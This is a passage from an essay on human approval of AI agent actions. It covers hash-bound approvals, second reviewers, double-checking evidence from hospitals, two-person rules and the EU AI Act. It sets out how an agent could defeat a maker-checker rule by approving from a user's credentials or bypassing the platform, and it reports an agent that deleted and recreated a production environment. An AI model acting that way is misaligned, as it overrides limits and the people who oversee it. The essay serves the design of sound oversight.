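The agent can't bypass the check by editing the approval, because the edit would invalidate the signature. The check also has to happen where the action takes place. If only the agent compared the hashes, a faulty or compromised agent could skip the comparison.

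A matching hash doesn't stop the agent from using the approval twice and buying twenty machines. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require each approval to carry a one-time number and an expiry time, and to permit at most one execution. The approval format in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has fields for creation and expiry times. Tsipursky suggests a five-minute limit for a narrow permission and warns against approvals that last as long as the employee stays logged in.

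An approval that doesn't bind the details lowers coverage, g, in the formula for residual harm, because no reviewer saw the order for fourteen machines before it ran. The weakness is common. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs for running agents and could test binding in eight. In four of those, the action could still be changed after approval. They tested only the software, not human reviewers.

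Banks have worked for years under a similar rule, which European payment law calls dynamic linking. The version that the United Kingdom has kept appears in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code she receives is valid only for that amount and that payee, so changing either one cancels it. The rule would catch the fourteen machines if the total price rose, but not a new delivery address, since the amount and the payee would stay the same. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has noted that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and that an account number is one possibility.

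### How strict should the match be?

Exact matching causes needless prompts, which tire reviewers. If the supplier lowers the total by one pound, the hash changes and the employee has to approve again. Software can avoid some of these prompts by putting each request into a standard format before computing the hash, so that a difference in spacing doesn't change the hash. But software can't tell on its own whether a different price matters. Tsipursky would cancel an approval only when the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially, so somebody has to define "materially" beforehand.

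AP2 offers another option for purchases made while the user is away. She approves limits in advance, such as at most twelve machines and a maximum total price. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the seller checks the order against her limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. Such an approval is a small standing rule, and it doesn't restrict anything the limits leave out. If they cover price and quantity but not the address, the agent may send the machines to any address.

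Reviewers sometimes want to correct a request instead of refusing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets reviewers approve, edit or reject an action. If the employee cuts the order from ten machines to eight, the software has to compute the hash from the edited order. Otherwise her approval would be recorded for the original order of ten.

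An approval can also become wrong while the order stays the same. The factory may have repaired the old machines, or a colleague may have bought replacements. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measures this kind of change in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running and check each proposed action before carrying it out. When the researchers repeated the check eight time steps later, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of proposed actions in the most stable system and 48.4% in the least stable. These were automated checks in simulations, so the percentages don't carry over to human approvals of purchases, but the difference between systems suggests that no single expiry time suits every kind of action.

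The paper recommends that designers add a rule for deciding whether an approval is still valid when it is used, and a fallback for when it isn't. In the machinery example, the software could check just before payment that the budget still covers the order and that nobody else has already placed one. If either check fails, it would hold the payment and ask the employee again.

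## Does a second reviewer make approval stronger?

If one reviewer misses too many harmful actions, an obvious remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends partly on what the software does when the two disagree.

In this illustrative example, two reviewers each refuse 60% of harmful requests (d = 0.6) and 10% of harmless ones (f = 0.1). We assume for now that their mistakes are statistically independent, so one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same request. If either can refuse, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Detection is therefore 1 − (1 − d)² = 0.84. Harmless requests must also pass both reviewers, so the false refusal rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

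Other voting rules give very different results. The last two columns show each rule's results for an agent that makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful.

| Voting rule | Detection rate | False refusal rate | Harmful requests stopped (of 10) | Harmless requests stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 99 |
| Two reviewers, either can refuse | 0.84 | 0.19 | 8.4 | 188 |
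| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 0.36 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 0.648 | 0.028 | 6.5 | 28 |

A second reviewer makes approval much weaker if either reviewer can approve a request alone. A company can end up with this rule by accident if it posts requests in a team channel where anyone may click "allow". A person with doubts may then leave the request for somebody else, who approves it.

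Requiring a majority of three reviewers barely improves detection, but it removes most false refusals. It also relies on fairly good reviewers. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is right more often than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time, and less often if each is right less than half the time. Anthropic's testers detected 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a majority of three would stop only 5%.

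When any one reviewer can refuse a request, adding weak reviewers helps, but slowly. It would take sixteen independent reviewers who each blocked 13.6% to match the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked. If each reviewer also refused 3% of harmless requests, the sixteen together would refuse 39% of those requests.

Some of the gain from a second reviewer comes only from refusing requests more readily, which a single reviewer could also do. If she refused 19% of harmless requests, as the pair does, she would catch about 74% of harmful ones. This estimate uses the usual signal detection model, in which the apparent danger of harmless and harmful requests follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A single reviewer could therefore achieve about 14 of the 24 percentage points that the second reviewer added.

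Software can express all of these rules with a few settings. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators vote on changes that agents want to make. The software rejects a change if anyone with a veto rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it approves the change if there are enough approvals and escalates it if there are too few. To let either of two reviewers block a change, the thresholds are set at two approvals and one rejection. If one reviewer approves and the other never answers, the software escalates the change. The design requires more approvals for riskier changes, and some of those also need human review.

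### When both reviewers miss the same action

Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. For example, half of all harmful actions might be obvious, with each reviewer refusing 95% of them, and the other half subtle, with each reviewer refusing 25%. The average detection rate is still 60%. Two reviewers who never speak to each other would stop almost all of the obvious actions but only 44% of the subtle ones, or 72% of all harmful actions, well short of the 84% in the table.

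There is a general formula for this. If each reviewer misses a share m = 1 − d of harmful actions, the chance that both miss the same one is

**m² + ρm(1 − m)**

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same actions. With m = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 28% of harmful actions and detection is 0.72, almost exactly as in the example. Put another way, the second reviewer catches 30% of what the first one missed, although she would catch 60% of all harmful actions if she worked alone.

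The one benefit of correlation is that the reviewers refuse fewer harmless requests. If their objections to these requests also have a correlation of 0.5, together they refuse 14.5% of them, rather than the 19% they would refuse if their objections were independent.

The correlation between reviewers' misses comes from differences between actions, not between people. Even if a careful seventh of Anthropic's testers refused nearly every dangerous command, a random pair would have about a 25% chance of including at least one of them, the same chance that the formula for independent misses gives. But a command that looks like routine cleanup to one reviewer probably looks that way to a second. Two database administrators may both approve the deletion based on `last_login` because neither knows that telephone customers never log in.

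Many people who work with double checks trust them even though they know both checkers can make the same mistake. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 86% agreed that a second person's check can catch an individual's errors, and 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. Schwappach and colleagues point out that both nurses work amid the same noise and interruptions and are prone to the same mental shortcuts.

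### When each reviewer relies on the other

So far, we have assumed that each reviewer is as careful as she would be alone. She may well be less careful if she knows somebody else will look too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. If each reviewer's detection rate falls from 0.6 to below about 0.37, the pair catches less than one reviewer did alone, even if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this happens once each rate falls below about 0.48.

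The Swiss survey suggests that some people do rely on their partner. Nearly all the nurses (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said some of their colleagues did.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, directly compares one person with two. In its second study, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They had to press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events, but failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

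On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The report gives these averages only for both crew sizes combined. Crew size had no significant effect on either kind of error. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), concludes that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

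The study was large enough to rule out the benefit that independence would give, though the second person may still have helped a little. If pairs had missed an event only when both members independently missed it, the overall average of 1.85 misses would imply about 2.6 for people alone and 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each size and the variation that Skitka reports, that gap is about four standard errors, so the analysis would almost certainly have detected it.

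The co-pilot was also in a weak position to help, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems while watching the same screen. A colleague who glances at an administrator's screen while doing other work is in a similar position. A second approver who examines the request herself and can refuse it has more power, but the experiment didn't test that arrangement.

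Training did more than adding a second person to stop participants from following wrong instructions. Those who learned beforehand about both kinds of error, following wrong instructions and missing unannounced events, followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither telling participants that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed.

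Other experiments have found that people put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If sharing a task doubled our reviewers' miss rate from 40% to 80%, two of them together would catch only 36% of harmful actions, even if their misses were independent.

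### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug and its dose before one of them gives it to the patient. Like an approval gate, this check comes just before an action that may be impossible to undo. Hospitals have also studied it for longer than anyone has studied the review of AI agents.

The best-known trial of a second reviewer took place in Australia in 1992. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, describes how three wards of a geriatric hospital alternated between having one nurse and two give medicines over 46 weeks. The wards recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The second nurse added 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile for dangerous drugs, but it is a lot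 of time for low-risk ones such as vitamin tablets.

The trial probably missed most errors. Alsulami and colleagues cite a British study that found errors in almost one in five doses, many times the rate recorded on the Australian wards. If the second nurse mainly prevented the kinds of error that the wards recorded, the 29% reduction would overstate her effect on all errors.

Their review covered research up to October 2010 and found only three quantitative studies, including this trial. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient "to either support or refute" double-checking. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later review reached a similar conclusion. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, agrees that there are few high-quality studies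 but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that the checks fail.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double check by a second nurse for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1%) were checked independently. For 3,296 doses, the check was primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking "Five milligrams, right?" For the other 231 doses, the check was incomplete or missing.

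Double checks had no significant association with errors where the hospital required them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Thirty-six doses are far too few to show much about independent checks. The result applies to primed checks, and it suggests that a second signature can take a lot of time while adding little safety.

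Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital left the choice to them. Among those 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people check better when they have a reason to ask for help. But the observers didn't assign checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general or less rushed.

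Some other results are more favourable. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions in a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. At least one dose was missing for 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a recorded double check (4%) and for 27 of the 192 without one (14%). The paper describes this as a 30% reduction, but its ratio of 0.30 means that omissions were 70% less common. More seriously, the researchers identified both the double checks and the missing doses from the nurses' paperwork, so a nurse who gave every dose but kept poor records could appear to have skipped both the check and a dose.

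In 2018, Douglass and colleagues tested double checks by planting errors for nurses to find. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double check, or midazolam, which didn't. When a double check was required, 33% detected a wrong dose and 100% detected a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when only one nurse had to check. The trial was small, and nurses may take more care with insulin anyway, so the second nurse may not account for the whole difference. Still, this is the best evidence that a second check can catch errors when people carry it out.

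### How to keep the second review independent

In independent review, each person examines the evidence without knowing the other's verdict. This is difficult to arrange on a busy ward. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses skip double checks. In observational studies, nurses carried out from about 50% to almost 100% of required double checks, often not independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second checks its researchers observed "largely performative", because the first nurse led the second through each item.

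An approval gate has some advantages over a hospital ward. Two reviewers can read the same request separately, and the software can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. It can also reject a second approval from the same person. Sending the second reviewer only the requests that the first one approved is a common way to save time, but it undermines her independence because she can infer that a colleague saw nothing wrong with them. In the earlier example, this would save her only 105 of the 1,000 requests.

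It helps to give the second reviewer something to work out, because hiding the first reviewer's verdict doesn't make anyone read carefully. Alsulami and colleagues define an independent check of a calculation as one in which the second person reaches an answer without knowing the first person's result. Before seeing the agent's request to delete old customer records, the second administrator could count the customers who have bought nothing for seven years. If she counts 9,000 and the agent asks to delete 41,212 rows, she has a reason to stop even if she has never heard of the telephone customers.

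A specific checklist may also help. Alsulami and colleagues describe a simulation in which ten Canadian nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with an old checklist and a new one. They caught 16 of 20 patient identification errors with the new list and 3 of 20 with the old. But detection across all error types rose only from 51% to 59%, and detection of pump programming errors did not improve significantly. A good checklist item seems to help mostly with the error it describes.

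### Has anyone tested two reviewers on an AI agent?

No published experiment seems to compare one human reviewer with two at an approval gate for an AI agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee these systems in real settings.

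The closest experiments to this question study people who receive AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using an AI system's advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups' decisions were fairer than individuals' by one measure, which compares accuracy across different groups of defendants. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, a later paper by Chiang, Lu and colleagues on a model that argues against the group's view, acknowledges that groups don't always use AI assistance appropriately. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) examines what happens when a person with an AI recommendation also receives a human peer's opinion. All three papers study people making a judgement with help, rather than trying to spot one harmful action in a long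 series of routine requests.

Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of a second reviewer directly by repeating Anthropic's study with a dangerous command in every session and randomly assigning one or two reviewers to each session. If two reviewers were independent, the refusal rate should rise from 13.6% to about 25%. An 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level would require about 175 sessions of each kind and about 525 people, half as many as Anthropic hired. If the second reviewer brought only half that benefit, the test would need about 620 sessions of each kind. It should also include reviewers who can see each other's verdicts, since many companies would probably set up their approval software that way.

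### What two keys protect against

Supporters of a second reviewer often cite the rules for nuclear weapons. The United States military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both.

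This two-person rule exists to stop one person who is malicious or has made a serious mistake. If an officer tries to launch without an order, her partner will recognise this at once and can stop her simply by not turning the second key. The rule fails only if both officers go along with the launch.

The two-person rule gives much less protection if the order itself is a mistake. Suppose a president orders a launch because of a false radar warning. Both officers check the order's codes and find them correct, but neither can see the radar, so adding a second officer, or even a third, doesn't help catch the mistake. The rule works well when the wrong act is obvious to anyone who isn't taking part in it, but it is weaker against subtle errors because they tend to look right to everybody.

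The same distinction applies to an agent with access to a customer database. If an angry employee tells it to delete the whole customer table, a second approver will probably refuse, because she can see there is no good reason for it. She is much less likely to stop the deletion that selects customers by `last_login`.

Multi-party authorization is the software version of the two-person rule. The system carries out an action only after a set number of people, such as two out of three, have approved it. Each approval should contain a hash of the request, so that everyone approves the same action. The agent must not have access to any approver's credentials, or it could supply an approval itself. Many organisations add separation of duties, which bars whoever requested the action from approving it.

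Requiring two people to approve an action protects well against stolen accounts. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given reviewer's account, a gate that needs one particular person's approval fails 1% of the time, while a gate that needs two people's approval fails 0.01% of the time, provided the thefts are independent. If either of two people can approve alone, the chance of failure rises to almost 2%, because the attacker needs only one of the two accounts. A company that adds a second person who can approve alone, so that work can continue while the first is on holiday, therefore makes itself easier to attack.

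An attacker who has compromised the agent or the display may not need access to anyone's account. In the invoice example, both reviewers could approve the transfer in good faith, because they would see the same ordinary-looking prompt.

### The European rule for biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act also contains a two-person requirement, but Article 14(5) applies it only to remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The requirement doesn't cover systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

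Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, an organisation using one may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users, so the exception could matter a great deal.

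An agent that turned people away from a stadium after matching their faces to a list of banned fans would have to wait for two people to confirm each match. The article does not cover an agent that deletes customer records or pays invoices. The Act also requires human oversight of other high-risk systems, but does not require two people to confirm their results.

The word "separately" suggests independent review, though the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. Under the Act's introductory recitals, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two logged verifications don't establish that the reviews were independent. The hospital also had many second checks, and almost none were independent.

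Two people matching faces are also likely to make the same mistake. The software searches a large database for the closest match, so when it picks the wrong person, that person will often look very much like the one on camera. A resemblance that convinces the first reviewer may well convince the second, who would add more protection by checking different evidence, such as whether the banned fan has an obvious scar or was in another city that day.

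## Which people should review, and with what authority?

A second reviewer adds most when she knows something the first one doesn't. Suppose an online shop runs its own payment service, and a developer tells a coding agent to reduce failed payments. The agent finds that many payments fail because the bank is slow to respond. It proposes changing the live service to charge the card again if no response arrives within five seconds.

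The change would charge some customers twice, because the bank may already have taken the money but been slow to confirm it. A bank can recognise a repeated charge if both attempts carry the same reference number, but this shop's service creates a new number for every attempt. The agent's code is short, passes the automatic tests and contains no mention of reference numbers.

### Five people who could approve the change

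| Reviewer | What they know | What they want | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer who set the task | What she asked for | Fewer failed payments, soon | The agent's session |
| A colleague on her team | The programming language and the team's habits | To help, then return to her own work | The change, unless the developer asks somebody else |
| The owner of the payment service | How the service numbers its charges, and what broke last time | A service that keeps running | The release, and if necessary the whole service |
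| A payments expert | That a slow answer often hides a successful charge | Correct payments | Often nothing, because her job is to advise |
| A compliance officer | What the shop owes to customers it overcharges | No breach of the rules | The project, in principle, but she may hear of it after release |

These are typical jobs, and in a small company one person may do three of them. The developer is the best person to notice if the agent strays from her instructions, for instance by deleting a log she needs. But here the agent has followed them. She asked for fewer failed payments and the change would achieve that, so to refuse it she would have to find fault with her own idea. A colleague can look at the change afresh, but the fault lies in how the new code interacts with a part of the service that the colleague may never have read.

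The service's owner is most likely to spot the problem, and the payments expert would probably ask the right question even without knowing the code. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers did better than beginners, which weakly supports choosing reviewers by expertise.

Expert reviewers prevent less harm when others can override them. Suppose an expert would object to 80% of harmful changes, but a project manager overrides half of her objections. With full coverage, her review prevents 40% of the harm (d = 0.8, e = 0.5). An owner who spots only 60% of harmful changes, but whose refusals always hold, prevents 60%. Giving the expert a binding veto would raise her figure to 80%.

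For this change, the shop should therefore require the owner's approval and let the expert veto anything that alters how the service charges cards. The developer should still read the change first to check that it does what she asked. The compliance officer can probably do more good by deciding in advance which kinds of change need whose approval than by reading code. The drawback of relying on the owner is that she may refuse sound changes too often, because she answers for outages and gets little credit for improvements. This would raise the false refusal rate, f.

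### Separation of duties and the maker-checker rule

Banks call their version of separation of duties the maker-checker rule. For example, a clerk, the maker, enters a transfer of £40,000 to a new supplier, and the software holds it as pending. A second employee, the checker, logs in with her own account, compares the transfer with the invoice, and releases or rejects it. The software does not let the clerk release her own transfer.

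The rule makes fraud harder because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and it gives a second person a chance to notice a mistyped account number. Accountants divide the work further, trying to have different people authorise a payment, hold the money, keep the records and compare those records with the bank's. These people need to be different and competent, but the checker doesn't need to outrank the maker.

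An agent makes it less obvious who the maker is. When the developer approves a change she asked the agent to make, the only human judgement behind it is her own, even if the shop logs the agent as the maker and her as the checker. Her approval protects the shop if the agent misunderstands her, but not if her request was a mistake or if she dishonestly told the agent to send refunds to her own card.

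### How an agent can defeat the rule

Many software teams have a version of the maker-checker rule in which the platform that stores their code won't accept a change until somebody other than its author approves it. An agent can defeat this without breaking into anything:

1. The developer starts the agent, which logs in to the platform with an account of its own.
2. The agent submits the change, and the platform records the agent's account as the author.
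3. The developer opens the change and clicks "approve".
4. The platform compares the two account names, finds that they differ, and accepts the approval.

One person has now requested and approved the same change. If the agent also has her login details, it can submit the change from its own account and approve it from hers without asking her. And if her permissions let her alter the live service directly, the agent can do the same and skip the platform. Coverage, g, is then zero for those changes, however good the official reviewer is.

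To close these gaps, the shop can give the agent its own account with fewer permissions than the developer has, and label each request with the name of the person the agent is working for. The platform can then reject approvals from that person or from any other agent working for her. The live service must also accept changes only from the platform, or the agent can still bypass the platform.

A shop with a single developer can't separate these duties. Accountants in very small firms have the same problem, and they compensate by having somebody else inspect the records afterwards. The shop's bookkeeper could compare each day's charges with its orders to find customers who had paid twice. This would raise q, the chance of later detection, though it wouldn't prevent the double charges.

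### Amazon's changes after its outages

Excess permissions played a part in a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. The *Financial Times*, as summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

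Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the incident to user error and a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had been "using a role with broader permissions than expected". In its statement, Amazon doesn't describe what Kiro did, but if the *Financial Times*'s sources are right, the two accounts are consistent, because the agent could do whatever the engineer's role allowed.

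Amazon confirms that it then introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (production being the live system). This could mean that a peer checks every change, or that a peer approves an engineer's access once, after which the engineer's agent may do anything that access allows. Only the first would be an approval gate for the agent's actions. The Stack points out that Amazon also didn't specify who counts as a peer.

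A more widely reported rule, which Amazon denies having, would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The *Financial Times* reported it in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, gives both this report and Amazon's denial. In its own post, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

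Leaked documents do suggest that Amazon tightened review in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of an internal note promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. According to NDTV, citing internal documents reported by *Business Insider*, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews before engineers changed any of 335 critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that these systems include ordering and payments. Amazon's denial may be consistent with these reports, since the two-review rule applied to every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI.

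A senior engineer's approval probably would not have prevented the one outage in which Amazon says an AI tool was involved. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and a senior engineer from another team might have trusted the same page. Someone who maintained the affected system would have been more likely to know that the page was out of date.

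### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Even the right job title doesn't guarantee effective review. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce risk only if she meets four conditions. The owner of the payment service might fail any of them.

**Causal power** means she can change what happens. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. If the shop releases the change on schedule whether or not she has approved it, her "refuse" button is a pseudo-option.

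**Epistemic access** means that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do to reduce the risk. For the retry change, she needs to know that each attempt gets a new reference number, and that she can ask the agent to reuse the old one instead of rejecting the whole change. The shop could train her for this by having her study the agent's past changes that caused trouble. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who meet a system's errors in training get better at recognising them later.

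**Self-control** means that the owner can choose any available course of action and follow through. She may lack it if she has been awake for twenty hours, or if her job is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention.

The owner has **fitting intentions** if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must invite the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. Her two duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who look weaker. The owner would have a similar conflict if her bonus depended on reducing failed payments.

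In the formula for residual harm, causal power largely determines enforcement, e, while the other three conditions affect the detection rate, d. A serious failure in any one of the four conditions can make review nearly worthless. Among the other candidates, the developer usually lacks fitting intentions, the colleague lacks epistemic access, and the expert lacks causal power.

Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and did not test them in an experiment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The conditions can therefore help identify the weak point in a reviewer's job, but can't be used to predict how many harmful actions the reviewer will stop.

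### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which develops the system, and Article 26 the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
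| Article 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. |
| Article 14(3) | The provider must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. |
| Article 14(4) | As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. |
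| Article 26(2) | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. |

Article 26(2) is the closest the Act comes to describing a good reviewer. "Authority" corresponds to causal power, while "competence" and "training" correspond to epistemic access. As Sterz and colleagues note, fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act. None of these provisions requires the overseer to be somebody other than the person who gave the system its task. A well-trained user with a stop button could therefore satisfy them while approving her own agent's work. (The separate two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers only biometric identification.)

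Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items, some as concrete as a stop button and others very vague. They warn that courts will have to work out what "effective" means case by case.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

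Even then, the duties won't apply to most of the agents discussed so far. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the Act has no legal category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but one that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties and, in some cases, product-security rules, but not the high-risk duties. The shop could therefore let the developer approve the retry change herself without breaching Article 14 or 26.

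### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight requirements can do harm even when organisations comply with them. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human involvement in automated decisions, and he cites evidence that people often can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. A government agency can still use the human check to justify adopting a flawed algorithm. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to the employee who approved the decision but had no real control over it.

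The payment service shows how this could happen with an agent. Suppose the shop knows that its agent makes too many mistakes but keeps using it because "a human approves every change". The owner gets 90 seconds per request and a display that doesn't mention reference numbers. After 3,000 customers pay twice, the shop finds her name beside the approval. The record correctly shows that she approved the change, but it doesn't show who chose the agent, the display and the time limit.

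Amazon's statements partly fit this pattern and partly contradict it. The company blamed "user error" for the December incident but also named the misconfigured permissions. After the AI-related outage in March, it said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which puts part of the responsibility on whoever built those systems.

Sterz and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that organisations should work out what effective oversight requires before they dismiss it. On their account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The owner with 90 seconds and a poor display doesn't meet these conditions, so it would be wrong to blame her. The shop could fairly hold her responsible if it gave her a working veto, the relevant facts and enough time. Several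 people can also share responsibility, so the manager who sets the time limit doesn't escape it by appointing a reviewer.

This answers the part of Green's objection about blame better than the part about ability. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could read and refuse, and the shop can't assume that the owner of the payment service would do better. Green wants organisations to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. The shop could test the owner by planting 20 faulty changes among the real ones over two months, and blocking the release of the planted changes whatever she decides. If she caught eight, her true detection rate would probably be between 20% and 60%, and the shop could no longer claim that her approval made the agent safe.

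### Time pressure and the cost of saying no

A reviewer may see the problem and still approve, because her interests differ from her employer's. Suppose a faulty change would cost a shop £200,000, while holding a sound one for another day of checks would cost £2,000. The shop should want the reviewer to hold any change with more than about a 1% chance of being faulty. If she holds a sound change, though, she has an unpleasant argument with her manager. If she approves a faulty one, suppose the consequences for her are only ten times as bad as that argument, because the change passed its tests and others share the blame. It is then in her interest to hold a change only when the chance of a fault exceeds about 9%. If she follows that interest, she will approve changes with a risk between 1% and 9% that the shop would want held, even if she is careful and alert.

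Harsher punishment for mistakes isn't a good remedy. If one outage could end her career, the reviewer might refuse changes with a risk of only 0.1%, and the agent would be of little use. Sterz and colleagues expect that accountability can both help and hurt oversight. A reviewer who must justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may stop overriding it. The shop could ask for a one-sentence explanation of each decision on a high-risk change, so that approving takes as much effort as refusing.

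A reviewer also needs the right to refuse in good faith without a penalty. Article 14(4) requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, but it doesn't stop her employer from marking her down for doing so. A company can promise this protection itself, and it should keep refusal counts out of performance reviews. Otherwise a reviewer who happens to receive many bad requests will look obstructive. But if nothing discourages her from refusing, she may do so whenever she has the slightest doubt, which is another reason to ask for an explanation.

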